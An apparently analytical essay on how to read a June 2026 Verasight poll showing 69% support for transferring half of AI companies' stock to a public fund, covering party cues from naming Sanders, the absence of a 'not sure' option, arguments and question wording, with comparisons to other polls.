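Political scientists call a politician's or party's stated position a "cue", because people can use it as a shortcut when they know little about a policy. Someone who has never thought about AI companies' stock might still have a view on whether Sanders tends to be right.

During the 2008 presidential election, the political scientist Stephen Nicholson ran an experiment much like Verasight's, described in a post on the *American Journal of Political Science* website (AJPS 2014). He asked people about immigration reform and housing foreclosures. One group read only the policy, one read that Barack Obama supported it, and one read that John McCain did. People were no more supportive when told that their own party's candidate favored the policy, but they were more likely to oppose it when told that the other party's candidate did.

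Verasight's results fit that pattern well. Republicans were much less supportive when they saw Sanders's name, and everyone else's support seems to have barely changed. Sanders is formally an independent, but he votes with the Democrats in the Senate and twice ran for their presidential nomination, so Republicans have good reason to see him as part of the other side.

Other experiments have found that cues also attract people. In *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, Coppock (2025) reanalyzed the experiments in a recent book on partisanship and found that a party's support for a policy raised approval among its own followers and lowered it among the other party's. If that happened in Verasight's survey, Democrats who saw the name should have been more favorable than those who didn't. The 3-point rise in "strongly support" hints at this, but no one can check unless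 Verasight publishes the full answers by party.

These effects vary widely in size. In one of the largest, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked whether keeping immigrant children in overcrowded holding cells was a human rights violation. It told some people that this was Obama's policy and others that it was Trump's. Among Democrats, 84% agreed when the policy was attributed to Obama and 95% when it was attributed to Trump. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in strong agreement was 19 points with Obama's name and 82 with Trump's. Respondents were judging something a president had already done, on a subject that bitterly divided the parties, so a bill about stock ownership should produce a smaller effect.

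Tappin and Hewitt give a more typical estimate in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*. In January 2021 they asked Americans about five issues, including foreign aid, single-payer health care and an audit of the Federal Reserve. For each issue, they randomly chose whether to show a respondent Trump's and Obama's positions, which were always opposed. Seeing these positions moved people toward their own party's side by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Tappin and Hewitt chose these issues because earlier research had found at least moderate effects on them, so the average effect across all political issues is probably smaller.

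Verasight's result is difficult to compare directly with Tappin and Hewitt's because Verasight named one politician instead of two opposing ones. Tappin and Hewitt told Republicans that Obama favored a policy and that Trump opposed it, while Verasight told them only that Sanders was in favor. If Verasight's question had added that President Trump preferred a much smaller, voluntary public stake, Republican support might have fallen further, or some Republicans might have taken Trump's position as a sign that public ownership was acceptable in principle.

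Some studies find very little effect. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) asked respondents to react to political statements, and a random half of the surveys labeled each statement as coming from a Democrat, an independent or a Republican. The labels made no significant difference in almost all comparisons. But these speakers were anonymous, and a party label is a much weaker prompt than the name of a politician people have watched on television for a decade. Nicholson's research also compared party labels with politicians' names and concluded that it was the politicians who polarized opinion.

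Cues also matter less when people have other information. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte (2025) ran experiments with 12,177 Americans, using 70 real news articles about political proposals. Each article had two versions, with and without the passages about where politicians stood, and those passages had mostly modest effects on opinion. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and Mckay (2026) found that giving people more information about a policy weakened the influence of cues, but getting them to think harder did not.

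Verasight's respondents read only one sentence about the plan, which made a large effect from the name more likely. Republicans who had also read about the annual payments, the seats on company boards and the cost to existing shareholders might have reacted less to the name, because they would have had more of the plan to judge. Their support could still have been below 48% if they disliked those details.

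### Respondents who already knew whose bill it was

Random assignment controlled what respondents read in the survey but not what they had read before it. Sanders's op-ed appeared on June 1, more than two weeks before fieldwork began. By June 6, Fortune (2026) had reported on a meeting between Sanders and Sam Altman about the plan. On June 8, the Guardian published a response by Sanders and Schneier (2026), *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (this Sanders is Nathan, not the senator). The senator then showed the bill to the Associated Press before introducing it, and outlets including Fortune (2026) covered it on June 18, the first day of fieldwork.

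Anyone who had followed this would have recognized the proposal without seeing a name. For them the two versions were effectively the same question, which makes the measured gap smaller than the true effect of learning who the sponsor is. If a share k of respondents already knew, and they answered as they would have with the name in front of them, then

measured gap = (1 − k) × true effect.

If 20% already knew who was behind the plan, a measured gap of 5 points would mean a true effect of 6.3 points. If 40% knew, the true effect would be 8.3 points. Support among people who didn't know would then be about 70% or 72%, respectively, instead of 69%.

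Verasight didn't ask whether respondents had heard of the proposal, so k is unknown, but it was probably well below half. The dispute between Anthropic and the government was also in the news that month, and in the same survey 56% said they weren't familiar enough with it to say which side they trusted more to judge a model's safety.

People may also have been influenced without remembering where the idea came from. When Tappin and Hewitt questioned the same people again three days later, without repeating the politicians' positions, about half of the original effect remained. The remaining effect was no weaker among people who hadn't given an opinion the first time, so participants weren't simply repeating their earlier answers. Someone who had skimmed a headline about Sanders and AI stock earlier that week could have been slightly influenced by it when answering the unnamed version.

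Others who had never heard of this bill might still have thought of Sanders, or of someone like him, because a plan to move half of an industry's stock into public hands sounds like the work of a left-wing senator. Respondents who skimmed past the name in the Sanders version were in effect answering the unnamed one, which would also shrink the gap.

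## No "not sure" option and no opposing arguments

In every version of the stock question, people had to choose for or against the plan, with no "not sure" option and no arguments to read first. The 69% result is therefore probably less firm than it looks. Leaving out "not sure" mainly affects the size of that number, but reading arguments could also change which side people take.

### Room for people with no opinion

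Three other questions in the June survey let people decline to take a side, and many did. When Verasight asked whether AI companies propose regulations to protect the public or to help themselves, 33% said they weren't sure or didn't have enough information. Another question asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 35% weren't sure. And 56% felt too unfamiliar with the dispute between Anthropic and the government to take a side.

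The 56% is a poor guide to the stock question because it came from a question about one news story. But forming an opinion on who should get the final say takes no more knowledge than forming one on a 50% stock transfer, and perhaps less. All 1,690 respondents answered the stock question, and several hundred of them would probably have chosen "not sure" if Verasight had offered it.

If a third of the people who saw the unnamed version had chosen "not sure", the result would depend on which side they would otherwise have picked.

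| Who opts out | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the published result) | 69% | 31% | – |
| A third of supporters and a third of opponents | 46% | 21% | 33% |
| Equal numbers of supporters and opponents | 52% | 14% | 33% |
| Supporters only | 36% | 31% | 33% |

If a third of supporters and a third of opponents had chosen "not sure", support would have been 46% instead of 69%, and opposition 21% instead of 31%. Verasight would then have reported that fewer than half of Americans support the proposal, although supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by more than two to one.

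That even rate is an assumption. People with no opinion might instead choose at random, half on each side. Removing them would take about 17 points from each side, and support among people with an opinion would be 52.3/66.7, or 78%. In that case, the forced choice made the proposal look less popular than it was among people with an opinion. It could also have made the proposal look more popular. Someone with no opinion might think that a fund for the American public sounds pleasant and click "somewhat support", in which case most of those opting out would come from the supporters.

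If 33% of respondents opted out and all of them were supporters, supporters would still lead by 36% to 31%. But support would fall below 50% if supporters made up more than 57% of those opting out (19 of the 33 points).

An experiment in Pew Research Center's *How adding a 'Don't know' response option can affect cross-national survey results* gives some idea of which people stop giving an opinion when a survey offers another option. Pew asked Americans how much confidence they had in Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, and let a random half say they had never heard of him. Without that option, 34% had some confidence in Modi and 42% had not too much. With it, those shares fell by 14 and 17 points, while the shares with a lot of confidence or none at all stayed about the same. Each of the two mild answers lost about 40% of its share, which is consistent with people leaving both at the same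 rate. But the two answers were similar in size, so the results would have looked much the same if each had lost an equal number of people.

If only people who gave mild answers to the stock question had switched to "not sure", again at the same rate on both sides, "somewhat support" would have fallen from 48% to about 24% and "somewhat oppose" from 20% to about 10%. Total support would have been about 45%, almost the same as if strong and mild supporters had switched at the same rate.

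A third may be too many, though. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, a week before Verasight's. The institute, which advocates oversight of AI, asked whether companies or the government should lead in setting AI safety standards, a question close to Verasight's about the final say. Only 14% were unsure, compared with 35% in Verasight's poll. Among people who chose, similar shares sided with the government, 72% in the institute's poll and 77% in Verasight's.

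Likely voters presumably follow politics more closely than adults in general, which would explain part of the difference. If only 15% of supporters and 15% of opponents had opted out of the stock question, the result would have been 59% in favor and 26% against. It seems reasonable to guess that Verasight would have found between 46% and 59% support with a not-sure option and otherwise identical wording.

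A "not sure" option would also have changed the comparison between age groups. In Verasight's question about the final say, 22% of people under 30 weren't sure, compared with 42% of those aged 50 to 64. If each age group had chosen "not sure" at the same rate on the stock question, and supporters and opponents within each group had been equally likely to choose it, only adults under 30 would have had a majority in favor, at 63%. Support in every older group would have been between 38% and 43%.

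Pew found the reverse in its experiments, where the youngest respondents were among the most likely to say they didn't know. So were women and people without a college degree. The Argument's *What women "don't know"* suggests that women hold themselves to a higher standard of knowledge before giving an opinion, both in polls and in everyday life. Verasight's report breaks its answers down by age but not by sex or education, so readers can't tell whether forcing a choice mattered more for some of these groups.

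### The dispute over offering the option

Pollsters have argued for decades about whether to offer a "not sure" option. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) reviews both sides. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that some survey answers are "nonattitudes", little better than random guesses. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's experiments in the 1970s found many "floaters", who say they don't know when a survey offers that answer but otherwise pick a side. Tom Smith argued in 1985 that offering the option reveals these nonattitudes.

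The case against a "not sure" option is that people use it to avoid effort. Jon Krosnick and colleagues found in 2002, using face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990, that a don't-know option encourages "satisficing", or settling for an easy answer instead of working out what one thinks. Offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest. Adam Berinsky added in 2004 that it lets people hide views they expect others to condemn, for instance on racial integration. A pollster writing in Quirk's, a market research magazine, also prefers to leave the option out, having found that most don't-know answers came from unwillingness to answer rather than uncertainty.

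Many survey organizations followed Krosnick's advice, so Verasight's format for the stock question was conventional. It is less clear why Verasight used a different format for three other questions in the same survey.

Elkjær and Wlezien ran a new test because the older research predates online panels. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, including a minimum wage and changes to the estate tax, and gave a randomly chosen half a don't-know option. People with less political knowledge were more likely to choose it. Among those who gave an opinion, people who had been offered the option were more confident in their answers than people who hadn't, as one would expect if some people guess when they have to choose a side.

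But the not-sure option changed the estimates of public opinion on only some of the issues, generally by one to three percentage points. The effects were larger on obscure issues, where the option could also distort the differences between groups. Most people were certainly less familiar with a compulsory transfer of stock than with the minimum wage, so the effect on the stock question could have exceeded three points. Even so, this experiment makes it unlikely that a not-sure option would have turned a lead of more than two to one into an even split.

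One participant in that study answered "don't know" about the estate tax, had to choose a few pages later, and wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid". That is too strict as a general rule, because a forced choice still measures which way people lean, which is worth knowing. But 69% is best read as the share who leaned toward the proposal. Verasight could have kept the format and added a follow-up question about how sure people were, as Elkjær and Wlezien did.

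Two weeks earlier, a related idea got much less support in a different question format. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults from the same panel saw seven policy ideas and ticked every one they would ask policymakers to adopt. The most popular, taxing AI companies and data centers to pay all Americans a dividend, got 39.9%. Free retraining for workers got 37.3%, and 8.7% ticked "do nothing".

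The 60% who left the box empty did not necessarily oppose the dividend. Someone who would have answered "somewhat support" to a direct question may not care enough to ask for it. This matters here because most of the proposal's supporters only somewhat supported it.

### Support after hearing both sides

The stock question described what the legislation would do and gave no arguments for or against it. Verasight's questions about regulation also gave no arguments, and they drew some of the highest support in the survey. For example, 89% supported requiring independent reviewers to examine the most powerful AI systems before companies deploy them. That question had no "not sure" option either.

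The AI Policy Institute asked about a similar topic but gave respondents arguments from both sides. It told them that some White House officials were considering a formal safety review for the most advanced models before release. It then said that supporters argued powerful AI should undergo checks, like other products that affect public safety, while opponents argued a review could create red tape, slow innovation and give officials too much control. The result was 65% in favor, 19% against and 15% unsure.

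Dropping the unsure raises support to 65/(65 + 19), or 77%. So about half of the 24-point gap between the two polls comes from the not-sure option. The arguments might explain the other 12 points, but so might several other differences:

- Verasight asked about review by independent, third-party evaluators, while the institute asked about a process that might come from an executive order. An objection to government control applies much more to the second.
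- Verasight interviewed adults, and the institute interviewed likely voters.
- Verasight used its own panel and removed people who failed attention checks. The institute used web panels and adjusted for failed checks by weighting.

Chance plays a part too, since the institute's margin of error is 4.2 points.

Comparing questions within the institute's poll avoids most of these problems, because the same people answered all of them and could always say they weren't sure. Three questions asked whether people agreed with a statement, such as that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and gave no opposing argument. Between 82% and 86% agreed with each statement. Six other questions, on subjects such as export controls, whistleblowers and government testing, gave arguments from both sides, and support ranged from 55% to 70%. Excluding people who weren't sure, support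 averages 92% for the first group of questions and 77% for the second.

Some of that 15-point difference has causes other than the arguments. The policies differ, and hardly anyone would oppose an off switch under any wording. People also tend to agree with statements put to them. But all six two-sided questions had lower support than any of the three one-sided statements.

Support for a ban in the institute's poll also depended on the alternative offered. When the choice was between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, 63% chose the ban. When the choice was between the ban and mandatory safety measures, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. The institute's write-up, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), emphasizes that mandatory standards beat every alternative. The change in support for the ban is more useful for interpreting Verasight's result,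 because many people who prefer a drastic policy to nothing will prefer a milder policy to both.

Verasight's respondents could only support or oppose a 50% transfer. Real alternatives in June included an ordinary tax and the smaller, voluntary stakes that President Trump and OpenAI favored. Some of the 48% who "somewhat" supported the transfer would probably have chosen one of these instead.

### What happens as the arguments get longer

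The AI Policy Institute's September 2024 poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, shows how support can fall as people hear more. California was then considering Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of large AI models. Critics had attacked earlier polls on the bill, so the institute wrote the questions for this one with Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI.

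The first question described the bill and summarized each side's case in a sentence or two. Of 1,018 likely California voters, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. After fuller arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. Another question named people and groups on each side, including Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, and the result was 48% to 33%. The supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15.

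Everyone answered the questions in the same order, so this wasn't a randomized test of the arguments. The wording also changed from supporting a bill to agreeing with one side, and the last question mixed arguments with the influence of famous names. Still, a skeptic helped write all the questions, so the opposing case is unlikely to have been weak. The bill's supporters outnumbered its opponents on every question, but by the last one they were no longer a majority.

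Counterarguments seem likely to reduce support for the stock transfer more than support for safety testing, since far fewer people strongly supported the transfer. Many respondents may also not have thought of the obvious objections, such as the cost to pension funds and retirement accounts or the fund's seats on company boards.

Reading about the possible yearly payments, or the bill's claim that the public helped to create AI's value, might also win over some people who were mildly against the plan. Support still seems more likely to fall overall, because there were more than twice as many mild supporters as mild opponents. If it fell by 10 to 15 points, as the comparisons above loosely suggest, 54% to 59% would still back the plan in a forced choice. If the question also had a "not sure" option, support would probably be below half.

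### The CSAIP and Blue Rose survey

The largest test of economic policies for AI, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), included arguments but no "not sure" option. It was published on August 28 and covers 79 policies, from wage insurance to a US sovereign wealth fund. CSAIP develops and promotes policies for spreading the gains from AI. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, ran the survey.

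Respondents read very short arguments for and against each policy, then had to either support or oppose it. CSAIP reports net support, which is the percentage in favor minus the percentage against. Since everyone had to choose, a net figure of N corresponds to (100 + N)/2 percent in favor, so +40 means 70 percent in favor and 30 percent against.

After the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies still had more supporters than opponents. The top 12 all had net support of at least +40, and 48 had at least +15, meaning about 57.5% or more of respondents were in favor.

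Verasight's stock question had net support of +37 without Sanders's name (69% minus 32%, using the published rounded figures) and +28 with it. Verasight and CSAIP both forced a choice, so their net support figures are on the same scale, but Verasight's respondents, unlike CSAIP's, hadn't read any arguments. A policy at +37 would fall just short of CSAIP's top dozen, and one at +28 would still be among the 48 that reached +15.

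The stock transfer would probably have ranked lower if CSAIP had tested it the same way. Of CSAIP's four policy categories, jobs and training did significantly better after the arguments than the other three, including ownership and governance. CSAIP also describes ownership policies and taxes as the least familiar ways of dealing with AI's economic effects. People should be easier to talk out of an idea they have just heard of than one they have supported for years, such as job training.

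A sovereign wealth fund on its own is also a milder proposal than the Sanders bill. A government can finance one in other ways, as Alaska did with oil revenue, so someone could approve of the general idea without approving of taking half of a company's shares.

CSAIP is fairly careful about the limits of its survey. It says that one-sentence arguments give only a first impression of how policies compare, and that popular policies aren't necessarily effective. It is less consistent in describing the opposing arguments, which the article calls "strong opposition arguments" in one place and "basic opposition" in another. The second description fits one-sentence arguments better.

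Blue Rose's earlier work on AI has drawn sharper criticism. In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that tends to oppose new restrictions on technology, calls a Blue Rose report on AI and the cost of living a messaging document for the Democratic Party. ITIF objects that the poll made people choose between helping workers and letting tech companies profit, as if no policy could do both. It also objects to a test of a political ad claiming AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure for which ITIF sees no credible basis.

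The complaints about false choices and the ad are reasonable, although testing an ad is different from measuring opinion. ITIF also says Blue Rose presented a "rigged" economy as an established fact and then treated the 64% who agreed as confirmation. That charge is weaker, because the slides from Blue Rose Research (2026) show that respondents could say America is rigged for the elite, that it is mostly fair to people who work hard, or that they weren't sure. The split was 64% to 26%, with 10% unsure.

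CSAIP's August survey avoids the worst of these problems by including an argument against each policy. Its results still depend on how good those arguments were, and CSAIP has an interest in many of the policies doing well. For example, a stock transfer would face a much easier test if the opposing argument were that it might slow innovation than if it were that it would cut into people's retirement savings. The California poll dealt with this by having an opponent of regulation help write the questions, and a poll on the Sanders bill could do the same.

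## "A fund owned by the American public" compared with government ownership

In July 2026, a month after Verasight's survey, CNBC asked voters whether it was appropriate for the federal government to own part of a US-based company. According to Opinion Today's *July 21, 2026* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that rounds up new polls, only 19% thought it was, 49% thought it wasn't, and 32% were undecided.

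Verasight's lack of a not-sure option explains only part of the gap between its 69% and CNBC's 19%. Leaving out CNBC's undecided voters raises the favorable share to 19/(19 + 49), or 28%, still 41 points below Verasight's. Verasight also asked about AI companies instead of companies in general, and about a specific bill instead of a principle. Its question said the shares would go to "a fund owned by the American public" and did not mention government ownership.

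### What the wording conveyed

"Require" was probably the least attractive word in the question. It accurately conveyed that companies would have no choice. A pollster trying to win support for the plan could have written that companies would "share" or "contribute" their stock.

"Transfer" is vaguer than "tax", the word the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders uses. People transfer property when they sell it as well as when they give it away, so some respondents may have assumed that the fund would pay for the stock. "Tax" makes it clearer that the fund would pay nothing. "Transfer" also suggests that the companies would bear the cost, when it would fall on their shareholders. People approve more easily of a cost to OpenAI than of a cost to their own retirement accounts.

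The word "tax" might not have reduced support much, though. The most popular item in Verasight's early-June list of AI policies began with the words "Tax AI companies and data centers". In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), conducted on June 15 and 16, RMG Research described Elon Musk as the world's first trillionaire and asked about a proposal for the government to "apply a special tax to take 5% of his wealth" and spend it on government programs. The proposal had 61% in favor, 27% against and 11% unsure. Among people who chose a side, 69% were in favor, the same as in Verasight's unnamed version. So a question can include "government", "tax" and "take" and still get a large majority, at least when one very rich man would pay and the share is 5%.

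Verasight was right to give the bill's figure of 50%, since "a share of their stock" would have been more appealing but less informative. Some respondents probably thought half was too much, while others may have thought an even split sounded fair.

Mentioning the votes and board seats that would come with the stock could have moved opinion either way. In the same survey, 49% of respondents wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, and 15% wanted the companies to have it. Support might therefore have been higher if Verasight had described the votes as a way to keep AI safe. It would probably have been lower if they had been described as political control of business.

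The question didn't define "artificial intelligence companies," so respondents had to decide which companies the bill would cover. Because the question omitted the bill's size threshold, some may have worried about small startups. Another question listed "AI Companies (e.g., OpenAI, Anthropic)" and "Big Technology Companies (e.g., Amazon, Google, Meta)" separately, although the bill would cover AI businesses in both groups.

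The description of the fund is the most favorable part of the question. It is close to the language of the bill's sponsor, Sanders, who promised the public "a direct ownership stake" in his June op-ed. Fortune described the same bill as subjecting AI companies to "50% government ownership". Both descriptions are defensible, since the fund is meant to benefit the public but a federal commission would control it. Individual citizens could not sell or vote shares. "Owned by the American public" could suggest a more personal stake, like one in a mutual fund, and it omits who would be in charge.

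Verasight also left out the possible yearly payments to citizens. This omission is the most likely to have lowered support, since most people would presumably like a plan better if they thought it would pay them. But a fair question would also have had to say that the bill doesn't guarantee the payments, which would have reduced the gain in support from mentioning them.

Verasight didn't use the term "sovereign wealth fund". Leaving it out probably made little difference to support, but it made the question easier to answer, because few people would have understood the term. In a February 2025 poll, only 10% of registered voters could correctly say what a sovereign wealth fund was, according to Napolitan News Service's *Pres. Trump's Sovereign Wealth Fund Order Earns Mixed Reviews* (2025).

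### Polls that named the government

That February poll contains the closest available contrast to Verasight's phrase. RMG Research interviewed 1,000 registered voters online on February 4 and 5, just after President Trump signed an order to create a sovereign wealth fund. The questionnaire, in an earlier Napolitan News Service *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), explained the term, then asked about creating such a fund "owned by the federal government of the United States". In response, 36% were in favor, 37% were opposed and 27% were not sure.

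Among people who chose a side, 49% supported the fund, 20 points fewer than in Verasight's unnamed version. The change from "American public" to "federal government" is not the only difference that could explain the gap. In Verasight's question, AI companies supplied the fund's assets. RMG's question didn't explain where the money would come from, so respondents may have expected to pay for the fund through their taxes.

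RMG surveyed 1,000 registered voters on August 25 and 26, 2025, shortly after Trump announced a deal with the chipmaker Intel. One question, reported in Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), began "Is it appropriate for the federal government to take" and ended "a significant ownership stake in a private company?" 23% answered yes, 56% said no and 20% weren't sure, which is close to CNBC's result eleven months later.

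Yet the same people had leaned toward the Intel deal just before answering that question. RMG called Intel "financially troubled" and explained that the company would give the government 10% of its stock in exchange for about $9 billion in grants. Of those asked, 43% favored the deal, 38% opposed it and 19% weren't sure. Only 23% agreed that such stakes are appropriate in general, so at least 20% of the sample must have favored the deal without agreeing with that broader view.

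People often reject a principle but accept an example of it. In a single poll, excluding those who weren't sure, 29% supported the principle and 53% supported the Intel deal. The deal came with a reason, that the government was getting something for its money, and with Trump's name. CNBC's 19% is therefore a poor guide to how people would have answered a question about the Sanders bill, even one that named the government as the owner.

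RMG also asked what the government should do with its Intel stock. It found that 32% wanted the government to keep the stock "so that it can influence the company's direction", while 43% wanted it to sell as quickly as possible. This is some evidence that the voting powers in the Sanders bill would put people off. But the fund would hold shares in AI companies, and voters may see more need for public influence over AI than over a chipmaker.

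A poll from the same month found more support for government stakes. PUP Research surveyed 600 people online on August 22, 2025, and weighted them to resemble midterm voters. The Washington Times (2025) reported that 62% thought the government "should have a stake" in companies that are part of national security and receive taxpayer support. The poll's 71% figure is for a different question, about retaliating in kind against China for making foreign companies work with local partners. Independents split 52% to 48%, so the question about stakes apparently had no "not sure" option.

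The table puts these results on the same footing as Verasight's by leaving out people who weren't sure.

| Poll | What it asked about | Support | Not sure | Support among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026, unnamed version | Moving 50% of AI companies' stock to a fund owned by the public | 69% | – | 69% |
| PUP Research in The Washington Times, August 2025 | Government stakes in national-security firms that get taxpayer money | 62% | – | 62% |
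| Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | 10% of Intel in exchange for grants | 43% | 19% | 53% |
| Napolitan News Service, February 2025 | A federally owned sovereign wealth fund | 36% | 27% | 49% |
| Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | A significant federal stake in a private company | 23% | 20% | 29% |
| CNBC in Opinion Today, July 2026 | Federal ownership of part of US companies | 19% | 32% | 28% |

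All the questions that named the government got less support than Verasight's, but their support ranged from 28% to 62%. The question with the least support included no reason for government ownership. The one with the most support was about companies that already receive public money, so a stake could look like a fair return.

Who pays also seems to matter. In June 2009, when the government was about to spend $50 billion on General Motors and become its majority owner, Gallup's *Most Disapprove of Majority Government Ownership of GM* found that 55% of 1,007 adults disapproved. The proposed stake was at least as large as the one in the Sanders bill, but taxpayers were buying into a bankrupt carmaker. The bill would give the public half of some very valuable companies for free. Some of the opposition to GM's rescue must have been about the $50 billion, and that objection wouldn't apply to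 the bill.

The parties' positions on government ownership depend heavily on who is in power. When Barack Obama was president, Democrats approved of the GM plan by 62% to 34%, while 78% of Republicans disapproved. In the PUP poll, conducted when Trump was in office and supported the Intel deal, 83% of Republicans supported government stakes and 51% of Democrats opposed them. Democrats were the more supportive party in Verasight's unnamed version, with 82% supporting the stock transfer, compared with 59% of Republicans.

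Changing "the American public" to "the federal government" in June 2026 might have reduced support more among Democrats than among Republicans. To many Democrats, the government then meant the Trump administration, and Trump would have nominated the first commissioners if the bill had passed soon. Young adults might have reacted similarly. In Verasight's survey, 72% of them thought Trump's policies had made their finances worse, compared with 58% of all respondents. The phrase "the American public" avoided this problem because it isn't associated with either party.

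### Gallup's experiment on bank takeovers

Every poll in the table differs from Verasight's in several ways, including the date, the sample and the policy. A Gallup experiment during the financial crisis changed only the wording. In February 2009, the government was considering a larger stake in Citibank, and commentators were discussing a takeover of other big banks. Gallup's *Americans’ Views on Bank Takeovers Appear Fluid* describes how Gallup and USA Today interviewed 1,013 adults by phone from February 20 to 22 and randomly split them into two halves.

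Half of the respondents heard a question about "the federal government temporarily taking over major U.S. banks in danger of failing". The other half heard "temporarily nationalizing" instead of "temporarily taking over". In both versions, the stated purpose was to stabilize the banks. Support was 54% for taking over the banks and 37% for nationalizing them.

If each half had about 506 people, the standard error of the 17-point gap is √(0.54 × 0.46/506 + 0.37 × 0.63/507), or about 3.1 points, ignoring any weighting. The 95% interval runs from 11 to 23 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Random assignment rules out the other explanations that complicate comparisons between polls, and both halves answered on the same days, by the same method, about the same banks.

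Gallup concluded that people hadn't thought much about the government owning banks, so the wording of a question could easily sway their answers. The same was surely true of AI companies' stock in June 2026.

It is less clear which of Gallup's two wordings distorted the result. Gallup emphasized that "nationalizing" had little appeal. But in a separate question, just 39% favored "giving aid" to failing banks and financial companies, about the same share as favored nationalizing them, though "aid" is not a frightening word. Perhaps "taking over" was unusually attractive because it suggested that the government would be tough on the bankers. The experiment had no neutral wording, so it measures the gap between the two but can't show which was closer to people's considered opinion. Similarly, Verasight's "a fund owned by the American public" might have inflated support, or "government ownership"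 might deflate it.

The experiment's main limitation here is that both versions named the federal government. It shows that the word "nationalizing" can reduce support, but it didn't test the effect of replacing "government" with "public". Gallup's proposal was also temporary and aimed at banks that were about to fail, while the Sanders plan would be permanent and apply to companies that investors value highly. Some people may have understood a takeover as a change of management but not of owner, in which case the two halves of the sample were partly judging different policies and the gap isn't purely an effect of wording.

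If "nationalize" had lowered support for Verasight's proposal by the same 17 points, support would have been 52% in the unnamed version and 47% in the Sanders version. Naming the government without using that word should have lowered it less. The February 2025 poll on a sovereign wealth fund suggests a loss of up to 20 points, but some of that difference must come from who would pay. The Musk question got 69% among those who chose, even though the government would receive the money. A loss of 5 to 15 points seems the most plausible guess. With a 15-point loss, 54% would still have supported the unnamed version, and the Sanders version would have split respondents almost evenly.

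Verasight could have tested this guess without interviewing more people. It could have written four versions of the question, combining each sponsor ("a Senator" or Sanders) with each owner ("the American public" or "the federal government"), and shown each version to about 420 people. It could then have measured the effect of the owner by comparing the two groups that read "public" with the two that read "government", and the effect of the sponsor by comparing the two groups that read "a Senator" with the two that read Sanders's name. Each comparison would have used all 1,690 respondents.

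With Verasight's design effect of 1.38, detecting a drop from 69% to 59% with 80% power takes

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.69 × 0.31 + 0.59 × 0.41) / 0.10² × 1.38,

or about 490 people for each owner. Verasight would have had about 845. The drawback is that each individual version would have had a wider margin of error, and the sample would have been too small to tell whether Sanders's name hurt more when the government was the owner.

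### Whether AI companies are a special case

Wording might matter less than this suggests if people see AI companies differently from other companies. Someone could oppose government stakes in companies generally but make an exception for an industry they consider dangerous or likely to take their job. In Verasight's survey, 72% agreed that AI would lead to fewer job opportunities.

The survey's final question asked whether eight types of companies do more good than harm, which lets readers check whether respondents were especially hostile to the industry. The table combines the "much more" and "somewhat more" answers and leaves out respondents who saw equal amounts of good and harm.

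| Companies | More good | More harm | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and financial institutions | 38% | 20% | +18 |
| Pharmaceutical | 35% | 31% | +4 |
| Artificial intelligence | 27% | 37% | −10 |
| Oil and gas | 25% | 40% | −15 |
| Social media | 16% | 51% | −35 |
| Prediction markets | 10% | 53% | −43 |
| Casinos | 10% | 60% | −50 |
| Tobacco | 7% | 75% | −68 |

AI companies had the third-best rating of the eight. That rank makes them look slightly better liked than they are, since the list includes tobacco companies and casinos, and AI companies' rating was close to that of oil and gas companies. If dislike of the industry were enough to produce 69% support for a transfer of half its stock, a similar proposal for oil companies should get at least as much support, but no one seems to have polled people about one.

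Across age groups, support for the transfer does rise as opinions of AI companies worsen. Among people under 30, 21% thought AI companies did more good and 38% more harm, a difference of −17 points. The difference shrank steadily to −1 among people 65 and over, and support for the unnamed proposal also fell with age. But the youngest group also rated oil and gas companies more negatively, at −27 points compared with −6 for the oldest. Their support for the transfer could reflect a wider suspicion of large industries rather than their opinion of AI companies in particular, and four age groups are too few to tell which.

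A September 2026 poll of Democratic voters comes closer to a direct test because it asked about several industries in the same terms. *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), from the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, reports the results. Its author, who favors nationalization, commissioned the poll, and the Center for Strategic Politics ran it. A supermajority supported "public ownership and operation" of health care and the electrical grid, and a slight majority supported it for railroads. Grocery stores were among the least popular choices. For AI, "far more" voters were in favor than against, which presumably means that supporters outnumbered opponents without reaching a majority.

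The industry clearly matters, because the same voters gave very different answers to identically worded questions about the power grid and grocery stores. But AI wasn't the industry they most wanted in public ownership, and support for public ownership of AI was apparently far below the 82% of Democrats who backed the stock transfer in Verasight's unnamed version. Part of that difference comes from the word "operation", since a government that runs an AI company does much more than one that holds half of its shares. Some of it may also come from undecided voters. Even so, the poll weakens the idea that Democrats will support almost any form of public ownership of AI companies.

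Distrust of technology companies has grown. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of voters considered Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% chose big government. In 2019, 35% chose Big Tech and 58% chose big government. This shift helps explain why a plan that takes from AI companies could be popular in 2026, and why polls from 2009 may overstate the resistance to it. But nearly half of voters still chose big government, and they had little reason to think of it when they read about a fund owned by the American public.

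## The questions listed before it

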